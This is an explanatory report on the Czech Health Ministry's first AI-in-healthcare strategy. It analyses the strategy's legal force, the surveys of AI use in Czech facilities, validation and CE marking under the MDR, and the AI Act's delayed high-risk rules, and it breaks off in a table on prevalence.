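# The Czech Health Ministry's First Strategy for AI in Healthcare (2026–2029)

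## What the ministry adopted and what came before it

The Departmental Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare 2026–2029 is the Czech Ministry of Health's first plan for using artificial intelligence (AI) in hospitals, surgeries and other health facilities. The ministry presented it on 24 November 2026. It covers software such as programs that mark suspected tumours on a scan, systems that estimate a patient's risk from laboratory results, and voice assistants that draft a medical record while doctor and patient talk. The ministry wants a single procedure for validating such tools (checking that they work and are safe before doctors rely on them), clearer rules on patient data, and a defined way for public health insurance to pay for the tools. Officials have yet to write the yearly action plans that will set out the concrete tasks.

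According to Domácí Politika's *Nemocnice dostanou jednotná pravidla pro AI i pro její úhrady* (2026), a news report drawn from the ministry's own material, the ministry acted because one hospital's success with a new tool does not carry over to others, which may have no common method for judging the tool's value or introducing it safely. The health minister, Adam Vojtěch, said that AI already helps in Czech hospitals (two thirds of the facilities in a ministry survey use or test it) but that they had lacked a shared procedure for validating and introducing it. He wants validated tools to reach patients wherever they can improve care, not only in selected departments.

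The strategy covers eight areas: technologies; education and digital literacy; ethics and regulation; the entry of innovations into healthcare; payment from public health insurance; recommended clinical procedures; science and research; and data infrastructure. The list is broad because a tool that works well can still fail to spread. For example, a radiology department may have a certified program and doctors who know how to use it, but no way to recover the program's cost from an insurer.

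Markéta Foldyna Hellová, the head of the ministry's health technologies section, told Brejlová in *Stát dohání pravidla na používání AI ve zdravotnictví* that fifty experts from healthcare, the civil service, universities and patient organisations helped draft the strategy. The ministry launched a portal alongside it, AI ve zdravotnictví ("AI in healthcare"). Patients can read there about what AI can do and where it is risky, including the danger of using it to diagnose themselves. Health staff should find professional recommendations and information on training.

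In a post shared on 29 November by the ministry's social-media account, Zdrávko ČR (2026), Vojtěch wrote that the strategy sets clear rules for introducing proven technologies safely and for protecting patients' data. That claim is premature. Brejlová points out that the concrete measures are not ready, and the ministry still has to produce the guidelines, clinical recommendations and payment procedure that Domácí Politika describes. So far the strategy offers aims, some principles (such as leaving the final decision on care to a human) and a list of work to do. The general practitioner Petr Kajzar admits in Root.cz's *Od hlasových asistentů k datovým standardům* that he is naturally sceptical of government papers, but he found this one surprisingly sober.

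### The Czech health system in brief

Czech healthcare is based on compulsory public health insurance. Employees, employers and the self-employed pay contributions, and the state pays for children, pensioners and some other groups. The money goes to health insurance companies, the largest of which is the General Health Insurance Company (VZP). The insurers sign contracts with providers and pay them for the care they deliver. According to the glossary of the Health Ministry's national e-health strategy, *Národní strategie elektronického zdravotnictví České republiky 2025–2035*, a provider can be a single doctor, a hospital or a pharmacy, and each needs a permit from a regional office or the ministry.

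The ministry drafts health legislation, founds and oversees the large university hospitals, and sets by decree the list of procedures that insurers pay for and the yearly terms of payment. A hospital that buys an AI tool therefore cannot automatically charge an insurer for using it.

A separate regulator, the State Institute for Drug Control (SÚKL), oversees medicines and medical devices. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment. It then needs a CE mark, which shows that it has passed the assessment required by EU law. A hospital that wants to try a device without a CE mark on patients must first get SÚKL's permission for a clinical investigation. SÚKL also receives reports of serious incidents with devices already in use.

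In spring 2026, the ministry said in its answer to a freedom-of-information request that there is no universal central approval for AI tools and that, outside the field of medical devices, it does not assess AI systems across the board (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví, *Odpověď Ministerstva zdravotnictví na žádost o informaci dle zákona č. 106/1999 Sb*, 2026). In practice, a tool goes through several layers of control, which cover how hard it is to install, its cybersecurity, its compliance with data protection law and other legal questions. SÚKL is involved only when the software serves as a medical device or is part of a clinical investigation. The system's operator, typically the provider, is mainly responsible for assessing risks to personal data. Two hospitals can reach different conclusions about the same product, a problem the ministry described in November.

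### What a strategy can compel

Czech authorities publish documents that have similar titles but very different legal force. Under the Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms, the state may impose duties only on the basis of an act of Parliament and within its limits. Hospitals, doctors and insurers must obey acts, decrees based on an act, and directly applicable EU regulations, but they don't have to obey a strategy.

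| Document | Who adopts it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | European Parliament and Council | Everyone within its scope, directly | AI Act (duties for makers and users of AI according to risk) |
| Act | Czech Parliament | Everyone within its scope | Act 325/2021 on electronic healthcare |
| Decree | A ministry, where an act authorises it | Everyone within its scope | Decree 444/2024 on medical records |
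| Government strategy | The cabinet, by resolution | Ministries and offices under the cabinet | National AI Strategy 2030 |
| Departmental strategy | Normally the minister | In practice, the ministry's own officials | AI strategy for healthcare 2026–2029 |
| Guideline | A ministry | Nobody by itself | The two AI guidelines of 2025 |

The ministry published its guideline on AI in administration in Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Věstník MZD ČR částka 9/2025* (2025), an issue of its official bulletin. The guideline is advisory by its own wording, although the same issue also contains orders capping the trade margin on medicines, which pharmacies must follow.

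The ministry's advice can still become binding on a hospital's employees if the hospital turns it into an internal rule. In the same guideline, the ministry recommends that providers use its text as a starting frame and adapt it to their own organisation, and it mentions disciplinary proceedings under a provider's internal rules.

Other passages restate existing duties. The guideline on clinical practice, published in Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Věstník MZD ČR částka 20/2025* (2025), cites section 41 of the Medical Devices Act for the instruction that staff need before they use a device. That section binds every provider regardless of the guideline. A few pages later, the guideline recommends a yearly refresher course but cites no statute for it. Readers therefore have to check whether a "must" in such a text is based on a law.

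The strategy's plans for insurance payment will bind insurers only once the ministry writes them into a decree or Parliament writes them into an act. Until then, insurers can choose whether to cooperate. The ministry has more leverage over the university hospitals, because it founded them, than over private surgeries or hospitals owned by the regions.

It is unclear who approved the strategy. Domácí Politika counts the deadline for the first action plans from the strategy's approval, but gives neither the date of that approval nor the body behind it. Kajzar, on Root.cz, calls the document "freshly approved", also without saying by whom. The word "departmental" does not show that the ministry approved it alone, because Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Implementační plán č. 2.3* (2025) also uses that word for Health 2030, the country's general framework for health policy, which the government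 adopted by resolution no. 817 on 18 November 2019.

The minister, rather than the government, probably approved the AI strategy. Neither Domácí Politika nor Brejlová mentions a government resolution, and approval by the minister would also fit recent practice at the ministry. The previous minister, Vlastimil Válek, approved the guideline on clinical practice at a meeting of the ministry's management, and Ministerstvo zdravotnictví also lists him as the approver of the e-health strategy, despite the word "national" in its title. This matters because a government resolution commits every ministry, whereas a health minister cannot give orders to the education ministry, and two of the strategy's eight areas, education and research, involve universities.

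### From a goal for 2025 to a strategy in 2026

The plan predates Vojtěch's current term. In an undated set of slides, *Umělá inteligence v českém zdravotnictví*, the ministry official Adam Gřunděl listed a departmental AI strategy among the goals for 2025, along with a round table, education, work on the AI Act and guidelines. He also listed obstacles to AI: the lack of recommended clinical procedures, financing, a conservative approach, and fear of anything new. The 2026 strategy includes recommended procedures and financing among its areas.

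Two guidelines appeared in 2025, but no strategy. Gřunděl listed three guidelines in his slides, on general use, clinical practice and building AI into a hospital's computer systems, and described each as "not a regulation but a guide". The ministry's National Centre for Electronic Healthcare prepared the guideline published on 25 June 2025. It is mainly for administrative work such as transcribing speech, planning shifts or answering enquiries with a chatbot.

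The November 2025 guideline covers AI in diagnosis and treatment. According to its cover pages, a draft for comment within the ministry was dated 30 September, and a version that took account of the comments followed on 20 October. Válek approved the text on 14 November at the 41st management meeting, and the bulletin containing it came out on 19 November. The ministry addressed the guideline to all providers that use or plan to use AI, whether bought or developed in-house, and again described the document as advisory. The guideline for hospital IT departments took longer, and officials were still working on it in the spring of 2026.

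By then Vojtěch had replaced Válek. At the start of 2026 the ministry created a section for health technologies under Foldyna Hellová, with a department for innovation, strategic development and digital technologies. Gřunděl, the official who had put the strategy among the goals for 2025, became the department's head and so kept a role close to the strategy under the new minister. The ministry also has a committee for AI in healthcare.

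In February the ministry published the results of its survey, *Národní průzkum využívání umělé inteligence ve zdravotnictví* (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví, 2026), in which 84.7% of the 105 respondents said they would welcome a single departmental strategy. This is evidence that respondents wanted common rules, but they had no draft to judge, so the survey doesn't show whether they would support the rules in this strategy.

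In its answer to the freedom-of-information request, the ministry said it would prepare the strategy during 2026 and present it at the end of the year. It did so, about a year later than planned in the slides. The answer also listed three questions that the ministry considered legally and methodologically unresolved: responsibility for decisions made by AI systems, the clinical use of algorithms that continue learning after installation, and a uniform method for rating the risks of AI systems in healthcare. The ministry added that it had no grant programme solely for AI in healthcare, but that researchers and companies could apply for general funding from bodies such as the Technology Agency.

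While the strategy was being drafted, the ministry signed a memorandum on 8 July 2026 with three partners outside government: the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence, the Czech Medical Association of J. E. Purkyně (the umbrella body of the specialist medical societies) and the Institute for Postgraduate Medical Education. According to the University of Ostrava's *A joint step towards safe AI in healthcare* (2026), the four agreed to work together on professional recommendations and guidelines, pilot projects, the validation of AI tools for quality and safety, and the education of health staff. Four months later, the strategy included largely the same tasks. The ministry could hardly manage them alone, since it has no radiologists or pathologists of its own to write clinical recommendations.

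A second agreement came two weeks before the presentation and covered more than AI. Kapuciánová (2026), in *Konec chaotického zavádění novinek v léčbě?*, reported on 10 November that key players in the health system had agreed on a way to introduce new treatments and health technologies under more uniform rules. The agreement responded to the same complaint that the ministry made about AI, that innovations enter Czech care without a common order.

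### Beside the two national strategies

Two other strategies already dealt with part of the subject, and in its spring answer the Health Ministry called them the basic documents in the field. One is the National AI Strategy 2030 (*Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030*), which the government approved in 2024. It applies to all sectors, healthcare among them, and has a separate area for the ethical and legal side of AI. Its background includes the first national AI strategy, from 2019.

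The national e-health strategy for 2025–2035 deals entirely with healthcare, but little of it concerns AI. It was drafted from February to September 2025 and has five strategic goals and 40 specific ones, which range from a national patient portal to electronic referrals and cybersecurity. Goal 5.4 is devoted to AI and provides for a competence centre that would supply hospitals with methods, legal frameworks and examples of good practice.

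Several of the AI strategy's eight areas have a counterpart among those 40 goals. The ministry had already planned for digital literacy (5.1), support for research (5.5), recommended clinical procedures online (3.3) and a standard form for medical records (4.3), without which an AI tool cannot easily read another hospital's records. None of the 40 titles mentions a common procedure for validating AI tools or a way to pay for them from health insurance, the two subjects the ministry put first in November 2026.

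## How many Czech facilities use AI

There is no exact count of the Czech hospitals and surgeries that use AI. The usual figure of two thirds comes from the ministry's February survey. The ministry does not approve AI tools centrally, so it has no list of the places that use them. In its answer to the freedom-of-information request, it pointed to a public register of medical devices, which includes AI products by risk class, and to the national Register of Contracts, where anyone can look up what a hospital has bought. Neither register records whether doctors use the tools, so estimates of use depend on surveys.

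### The ministry's survey of February 2026

The ministry received 105 completed questionnaires, each with 30 questions, in what it says was its largest survey on AI so far. Of the respondents, 67.6% (71) use or test AI in clinical practice, and 45.7% (48) see a significant benefit from it there. Pilot projects interested 41.9% (44), and about twice as many wanted a common strategy.

Respondents rated the benefit on a five-point scale of agreement, but the ministry does not explain in its slides which answers it counted as "significant". Since 71 respondents use or test AI and only 48 see a significant benefit, at least 23 users and testers have not seen one.

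The radiology figure is harder to interpret because the ministry does not say which respondents it covers. It reports that 82.9% use or test AI in radiology, compared with 67.6% in clinical practice as a whole. Since radiology is part of clinical practice, the 82.9% should refer to a smaller group of respondents, most likely the 71 who use or test AI. No whole number out of 71 gives 82.9%, but 58 out of 70 does, so one of the 71 may have skipped the question. In that case, about 55% of all respondents use or test AI in radiology. Alternatively, the ministry may have counted only facilities with a radiology department. The figure also matches 87 of all 105 respondents, but then at least 16 must have contradicted their own answer about clinical practice or understood the two questions differently. Without the underlying counts, the figure can't be taken as the share of Czech facilities with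 AI in radiology.

Brejlová reports from the same survey that 39% of facilities have no internal rules for using AI and almost 30% follow only informal practices, which leaves a little over 30% that could have formal rules. If these are shares of all respondents, more than half of the facilities that use or test AI do so without formal rules, even if every facility with formal rules uses or tests AI. This is a better argument for a common procedure than the two-thirds figure, which could equally mean that hospitals are managing well without one.

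### Using, testing and treating patients

The ministry counted users and testers together. Brejlová's wording is broader still, because she counts institutions that use AI or have "at least tested" it, which would include a hospital that tried a program last year and rejected it. A hospital can also test a program on old scans without affecting any patient's care.

A hospital that says it uses AI may be using it in several ways. In *Poskytnutí informací podle zákona č. 106/1999 Sb., o svobodném přístupu k informacím* (2026), a reply to a request for information, the General University Hospital in Prague (Všeobecná fakultní nemocnice v Praze) listed two AI tools in operation for medical imaging. One searches brain scans for signs of ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery). The hospital chose it by tender and has a contract with the supplier. The other, which is on loan, marks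 suspicious findings on chest X-rays. The hospital was also testing software that transcribes calls to its switchboard. Employees may also use ordinary office programs with AI functions, which the hospital does not systematically record.

The hospital estimated that several employees would need two to three weeks to find and legally review all the documents the applicant wanted, because the documents were spread across clinics, the IT department, the research office and other units. Someone who fills in a ministry questionnaire for a hospital of that size may well not know about every AI tool used there.

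Some facilities may have returned more than one questionnaire. The ministry reports its percentages as shares of respondents, and some questions, such as the one on preferred training, ask for a personal opinion. Unless the ministry limited each facility to one reply, two doctors from the same hospital could both have answered.

Breast screening is one of the few fields with a figure for AI use that excludes testing. Jan Daneš, who chairs the ministry's breast screening commission, said in July 2026 that about 30% of mammography sites already used AI and that many others were testing it, according to Týden.cz's *Smlouvy zdržují AI ve zdravotnictví. Její přínos pro mamografii je přitom klíčový* (2026). This is an expert's estimate, given at an event where the company Carebot was launching a mammography product. Still, it suggests that a figure combining use and testing can be much higher than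 one for use alone. At the same event, Gřunděl said that a contract between a facility and a manufacturer could take up to nine months, mainly because of data protection and cybersecurity. A hospital that has finished its trial and wants to buy can therefore still be counted as testing for most of a year.

Even a reliable count of sites using AI would not show how many patients it is used on. Czech sites carry out over a million screening mammograms a year, according to Carebot's Matěj Misař. If the 30% of sites with AI are the large ones, they might examine half of all the women screened. If they are small, or if their doctors switch the program on only for difficult cases, the share of women screened with AI could be well under 30%. The ministry's survey has the same problem. It counts a hospital with one tool in one department the same as a hospital that uses AI everywhere, so it can't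 measure progress towards Vojtěch's aim of taking validated tools beyond selected departments.

### Who answered

If the 105 respondents were a random sample of Czech providers, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the number of answers. With p = 0.676 and n = 105, the margin would be about 9 percentage points, putting the true share between 59% and 77%.

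The ministry does not explain in its slides how it recruited the respondents. Under "number of respondents approached" it gives only the 105 completed questionnaires, so the response rate cannot be calculated. Facilities presumably chose whether to answer, and a hospital that has just introduced an AI tool has more reason to answer 30 questions about AI than a hospital without one.

Unequal response rates can distort the result far more than chance. Suppose the ministry had approached 400 facilities, of which 160 (40%) used or tested AI. If 71 of those 160 replied, but only 34 of the other 240, the ministry would have received 105 answers and found that 67.6% use or test AI. The true share of 40% would be far outside the calculated margin of error. Surveying ten times as many facilities with the same response rates would shrink the margin to about 3 points, but the result would still be 67.6%.

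The ministry also broke down the respondents by region and type of provider. This helps show whether part of the country is missing, but not whether AI users within each region were more willing to answer than non-users.

Only 7.3% of Polish healthcare providers used AI in diagnosis and treatment, according to *IX Edycja Badania stopnia informatyzacji podmiotów wykonujących działalność leczniczą* (2026), a survey by the state's e-health centre, Centrum e-Zdrowia. The centre used the complete official register of providers, sent individual links to 85,324 of them in late 2025 and received 9,823 valid answers, a response rate of 11.5%. It weighted the answers to match the make-up of the register, but warned that weighting does not remove the limits of a voluntary survey.

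The ninefold gap between the Czech and Polish figures is not a reliable measure of how the two countries compare, because most of the Polish respondents were outpatient practices. Only 10.9% of those practices expected to use AI within the next twelve months, against 40.9% of Polish hospitals. The Polish figures do come from a known population, however, and Centrum e-Zdrowia published the response rate for each type of provider (55.8% for hospitals and 10.2% for outpatient care), so readers can judge how far to trust each result.

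The Czech state could do something similar. The Czech Statistical Office's *Metodologie* describes a yearly form, with a module on information technology, that goes to all health facilities. The Supreme Audit Office (NKÚ) puts the 2016 return rates at 83.43% for independent doctors' surgeries and 85.32% for pharmacies. A few questions about AI on that form would also reach facilities with no interest in the subject.

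### Two earlier surveys

The ministry's figure looks like a small increase on an earlier one. CzechTrade, the state's export agency, reported in *Two-Thirds of Czech Hospitals Utilise Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that 64% of Czech hospitals used some form of AI in diagnostics or data processing. Of the country's hospitals, 70% took part in the survey behind that figure, which was presented at a conference of the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence.

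That response rate is high, but the 30% of hospitals that did not answer could change the result considerably. If the 64% refers to the hospitals that answered, the true share of Czech hospitals using AI could range from about 45% if none of the others used it to 75% if all of them did. About 45% of the hospitals' representatives in the survey said that AI supported their clinical practice, 15% found it misleading or of no benefit, and the rest had not yet decided. The ministry's 2026 slides contain no comparable figure for disappointed users.

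A survey by the ministry's National Centre for Electronic Healthcare (NCEZ) came between the two and produced a much higher result. According to NCEZ's *Umělá inteligence je už běžnou součástí českých nemocnic* (2025), the centre approached 41 hospitals, and all 33 that replied said they actively used AI. Even if none of the other eight did, the share among the 41 would be 80%, so non-response matters less than how the hospitals were chosen. Czechia has roughly 200 hospitals, and the centre did not explain in its press release how it picked the 41.

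The centre also listed the most common uses as radiology (22.9%) and administration (15.3%). These are probably shares of all the uses the hospitals mentioned. They can't be shares of the hospitals, because no whole number out of 33 gives either figure. The 22.9% from 2025 and the 82.9% from 2026 therefore don't show that AI use in radiology almost quadrupled in a few months.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
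|---|---|---|---|
| Czech AI association, late 2024 (reported by CzechTrade) | 70% of Czech hospitals | Some form of AI in diagnostics or data processing | 64% |
| NCEZ, July 2025 | 33 of the 41 hospitals approached | Active use, administration included | 100% |
| Ministerstvo zdravotnictví, February 2026 | 105 respondents from several types of provider | Use or testing in clinical practice | 67.6% |

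The three surveys probably measured different things in different groups. Read as a series, their results would mean that every hospital had adopted AI by the summer of 2025 and that a third of them had given it up by the following February. The first and last surveys don't establish a trend either, because the difference between 64% and 67.6% is smaller than the sampling error of the 2026 survey alone, and the later question excluded administrative uses but included testing. AI use in Czech hospitals has probably grown since 2024, but to measure the growth the ministry would have to ask the same facilities the same question again.

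### The examples from radiology

The ministry illustrated its survey results with examples from medical imaging. Two of the five people listed on its slides head hospital departments in that field, imaging at Motol University Hospital and nuclear medicine at the General University Hospital. The ministry named the benefits as better diagnosis, less contrast agent, faster examinations and lower radiation doses.

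Two of the examples concern speed. The time of an examination falls from 4:02 to 2:19 in one and from 4:35 to 1:35 in the other, savings of 43% and 65% if the times are in minutes and seconds. The scans probably come from magnetic resonance imaging, where software can reconstruct a usable picture from fewer measurements. The examples are good evidence that a particular scan can take much less time, which helps patients who have to lie still, but weak evidence about waiting lists. A patient also has to get ready, get into position and often undergo several scans in one visit. If a hospital books 20 minutes per patient and shortens one scan by 1 minute and 43 seconds, it saves less than 9% of the appointment. The ministry also does not state how many patients the times come from or whether radiologists found the faster pictures equally good.

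AI of this kind often comes built into the scanner or its software, and NCEZ found in 2025 that some hospitals had AI as part of their medical equipment. A hospital that replaces an old scanner may therefore become a "user of AI" without deciding to introduce it, and it counts the same in the survey's main figure as a hospital that uses a program to look for tumours.

Another example is bone age, which doctors estimate from an X-ray, usually of the hand, when they suspect a child is growing too fast or too slowly. The slide lists two margins of error, ±8 months and ±4 months, presumably the first without AI and the second with it.

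Halving the error would be useful, but the ministry does not define "error", which could mean the largest deviation or a typical one. There is also no obvious true value to compare with, and researchers commonly treat the average estimate of several experienced doctors as the correct answer. A program that comes close to that average is more consistent than a single doctor. Finding out whether children receive better treatment as a result would require comparing doctors' decisions with and without the program.

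## What must be checked before a tool is used on patients

A program that estimates bone age can have a CE mark, do well in a study abroad and still give poor estimates in a particular Czech hospital. People use the word "validation" for the check on each of these points. Legal conformity means that the product meets the law's requirements for the use its maker declares. Clinical evidence comes from studies of how well the product works on patients. A local check means that a hospital has tried the tool on its own patients, with its own equipment, and found the results good enough. (Developers also speak of "validation data", which they use to tune a model before its final test.)

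Neither Domácí Politika nor Brejlová explains which of these the ministry's single procedure would cover. The ministry complains that one hospital's success does not carry over to the next, which suggests that the procedure would cover the local check, because the legal requirements are already the same in every hospital.

### The layers of control

There is no central approval, so a tool goes through the four checks the Health Ministry listed in its spring answer, which cover installation, cybersecurity, data protection and law. For a program that reads X-rays, hospital technicians would check whether it can open images from the hospital's archive and whether it sends them to an outside server. Lawyers and the data protection officer would review the contract and what the supplier may do with patients' data.

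None of this shows whether the program finds broken bones. If the program is a medical device, its maker had to collect evidence that it does. Nobody is required to check the accuracy of other software, so it may go unchecked unless the hospital tests it.

The ministry went a little further in its November 2025 guideline, *Metodický pokyn poskytovatelům zdravotních služeb k problematice umělé inteligence pro klinickou praxi* (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví, 2025). It advises hospitals to put every proposal to use AI through an internal approval process. This process "may" include a review of the technical documentation, the clinical validation and compliance with the law, so a hospital could follow the advice without reviewing the clinical validation.

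That is a real risk because the IT department often decides whether a hospital introduces AI. It was the most common answer (49.1%) when NCEZ asked hospitals who decides, ahead of technical and research teams. IT staff can judge how secure a program is, but they need doctors to judge its mistakes. The planned guideline for IT departments is unlikely to help with this because, according to Gřunděl (2025), it emphasizes cybersecurity.

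### From intended purpose to CE mark

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) applies to software if the purpose its maker declares makes it a medical device. A related regulation, the IVDR, covers tests on samples such as blood, including the software that interprets them. Neither regulation uses the term "AI system", so a neural network falls under the same rules as any other program. According to the Czech Health Ministry, only the maker can decide whether a product is a medical device. A hospital should ask the supplier, because the hospital's own guess may be wrong.

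The maker then works out the risk class, which runs from I (the lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that gives doctors information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans can therefore be in class III.

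Makers of class I software can normally assess their own product. For class IIa and above, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess devices. It examines the technical documentation, the maker's quality management and the clinical evaluation, in which the maker gathers evidence that the device is safe and performs as declared. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is valid throughout the EU, so a foreign tool can reach Czech hospitals even if no Czech authority has assessed it.

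A CE mark covers legal conformity and some clinical evidence. The maker may have gathered that evidence in another country, on one brand of scanner, or only from adults. The ministry warns hospitals not to use a tool on children if its maker validated it for adults, and not to run an algorithm for lung CT scans on images of another part of the body. The instructions for use state these limits, and a hospital should read them before buying the tool.

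A weakness of relying on declared purpose is that makers have a reason to describe a product as a general tool, since certification takes time and money. The same language model can be a medical device if a company sells it as a diagnostic assistant and an ordinary program if the company sells it as a writing aid, even though a doctor could type the same symptoms into both. In doubtful cases, the ministry recommends treating the software as a device and checking whether it has a certificate. This is sensible, but a hospital can't force a maker to apply for certification and can only refuse to use the product.

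### Cases at the boundary

The ministry's annex to the guideline lists examples of software on both sides of the line, many of them pairs of similar products.

| Area | Not a medical device | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Turning speech into text | Text with proposed diagnoses or doses |
| Clinical guidelines | Full-text search | A recommendation for a particular patient |
| Patient record | A timeline or summary without conclusions | Warnings about doses or drug interactions |
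| Order of patients | Booking by calendar | Triage of urgent patients (often) |
| Chatbot | Answers to organisational questions | Assessment of symptoms |

Decision-support software that reads a patient's kidney values and proposes a dose is a medical device, typically in class IIa or IIb, while a search engine that finds the paragraph on dosage in a clinical guideline is a reference tool.

Forecasts of bed occupancy don't count as medical devices, because they help managers plan and have no direct effect on decisions about individual patients. But much depends on how the program makes its forecast. It could extrapolate from previous winters, or it could estimate when each patient on the ward will be well enough to go home and add up the results. The ministry writes that any suggestion that software predicts a particular patient's state of health is a reason to assess it as a device. If doctors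 can see the individual estimates and might discharge someone because of them, the program looks much more like decision support than planning.

Dictation software is harder to classify because the ministry's guideline is not quite consistent. Under the annex, plain transcription is not a medical device, but under the main text, a speech-to-text system may be one if its output influences clinical decisions. Taken literally, the main text would cover almost every dictation program, since a doctor may well act on a record that reads "50 mg" when a colleague dictated "15 mg". The annex is closer to the MDR, which classifies software by the purpose its manufacturer declares rather than by what an error could cause.

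No notified body assesses software that is not a medical device, and no one has to report incidents involving it to SÚKL. The supplier and the hospital must still follow rules on cybersecurity, data protection and product liability, but these don't require anyone to measure accuracy. An inaccurate bed forecast can still harm patients, for example if managers postpone operations because they expect a full ward. A common procedure would add most to the existing requirements for tools of this kind, if the ministry decides to include them.

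### Tools that a hospital builds itself

A hospital that develops a diagnostic program for its own use takes on the role of manufacturer. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts it from CE marking and notified body assessment only if the program meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, the hospital has a quality management system, and it justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs equally well. The Health Ministry also calls it a fundamental condition that the hospital not provide or sell the program to a third party with a different company registration number.

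This condition conflicts with the strategy's aim of spreading proven tools. Suppose the university hospital in Brno writes a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the program works well there for two years. Brno can't pass it on to the university hospital in Olomouc, even free of charge, because the two are separate legal entities, although the ministry founded both.

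The ways around the obstacle are slow. Olomouc could develop its own program from Brno's published method and take on the maker's role, or Brno or a company could have the program certified and offer it to any hospital in the EU. But a hospital has little experience of certification and no sales from which to recover the cost. The ministry can't remove the condition through a strategy, because the condition is part of an EU regulation. It could help hospitals with certification, but neither Domácí Politika nor Brejlová mentions such a plan.

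### Testing a tool on patients

Developers do not need SÚKL's permission to train and test an unfinished tool on separate, anonymised data, such as old scans without names. For tests on patients, the Health Ministry describes three kinds of clinical investigation, which differ in purpose.

A maker that needs evidence for a CE mark conducts an investigation under Article 62 of the MDR. SÚKL must authorise the investigation and assesses whether the software is safe to use in it, while an ethics committee reviews the ethics.

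Article 74 covers studies of products that already have the mark and that doctors use for the declared purpose. A maker may want to know, for example, whether its lung program misses more tumours in smokers. If the study only compares the program's results with the doctors' usual findings, the maker does not have to notify SÚKL. If patients undergo additional invasive or burdensome procedures, such as an extra biopsy, the maker must notify SÚKL 30 days before the study starts.

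Investigations with other scientific or clinical aims fall under Article 82. For example, a university team might test whether an uncertified program could help doctors choose between two treatments, with no plan to put it on the market. The MDR leaves the rules for such studies to the member states, and in Czechia SÚKL assesses the studies. For laboratory tests, the IVDR provides for similar trials called performance studies, which the ministry expects to be less common with AI.

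A hospital may prefer a less formal test. It could run a program in the background on each day's scans, hide the results from the doctors and compare them with the doctors' reports a month later. This is probably the simplest local check for a product with a CE mark. The legal position is less clear for a product without one, because the scans come from current patients and may not be anonymous, even though nobody's treatment changes. The ministry's guideline does not cover this case, and a common procedure could usefully settle it.

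### The AI Act's high-risk category

The AI Act will add requirements to those of the MDR, but most of the new ones do not apply to medical devices yet. An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the act, which includes the triage of emergency patients. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that most AI medical devices need assessment by a notified body and are therefore automatically high-risk. The exceptions are devices that their makers can certify themselves, such as some in class I.

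The product route also doesn't seem to cover a program that a hospital builds for itself, because no notified body assesses it. If so, the AI Act's strictest requirements would not apply to the programs with the least outside control under the MDR, unless they have a use listed in Annex III.

Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the systems so a person can oversee them. Hospitals will have duties as users. *Obligations of healthcare providers when using artificial intelligence systems* (Doležal and Doležal, 2026) analyses these duties for clinical practice.

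The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. The table shows the old and new dates, based on the comparison in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

| Obligation | Original date | Date in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
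| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The ministry wrote its guideline before this change. The ministry says in it that the AI Act classifies most medical AI as high-risk, but gives no dates, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the high-risk duties already apply.

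The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that makers could follow to show that they comply. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. If the Czech ministry writes its validation procedure in 2027, the European standards may still be incomplete, and the ministry may have to revise the procedure later.

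Even after August 2028, many hospital tools will not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Cooley points out that makers can keep selling a model that was on the market before the deadline, as long as its design does not change significantly. A radiology department could therefore buy two similar programs in 2029, only one of which has met those requirements. Both would have a CE mark, so a common procedure should require hospitals to ask which rules the maker followed.

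The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health. Software that speeds up magnetic resonance scans is a difficult case. Its purpose is to save time, but it probably still counts because a patient could be harmed if it blurred out a small tumour.

There could also be a shortage of assessors. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the European Union allows notified bodies for medical devices, under certain conditions, to assess high-risk AI too. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules start to apply to devices. Team-NB, the association of these bodies, expects in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that its members may then need a new designation under the AI Act. Makers would still go through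 one combined assessment, but they might have to wait for it.

The dates for medical devices may still change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the MDR and IVDR to another section of the AI Act's Annex I, which would limit how far the act applies to devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The industry wanted a single procedure under the device rules. The July amendment did not provide one, as the industry association MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026), but the Commission's proposal is still pending. Team-NB argues that developers would face the same requirements under either section, because the EU would otherwise have written them into the device regulations.

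The July amendment requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already provides equal protection. Until then, makers have to prepare for both sets of rules.

### Why a good result may not transfer

A tool can meet every legal requirement, be supported by good studies and still be of little use in another hospital. The simplest reason is that the disease may be rarer there.

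Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90 of every 100 healthy people unflagged. A specialist clinic and a general practice each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease (prevalence) | 10% | 1% |
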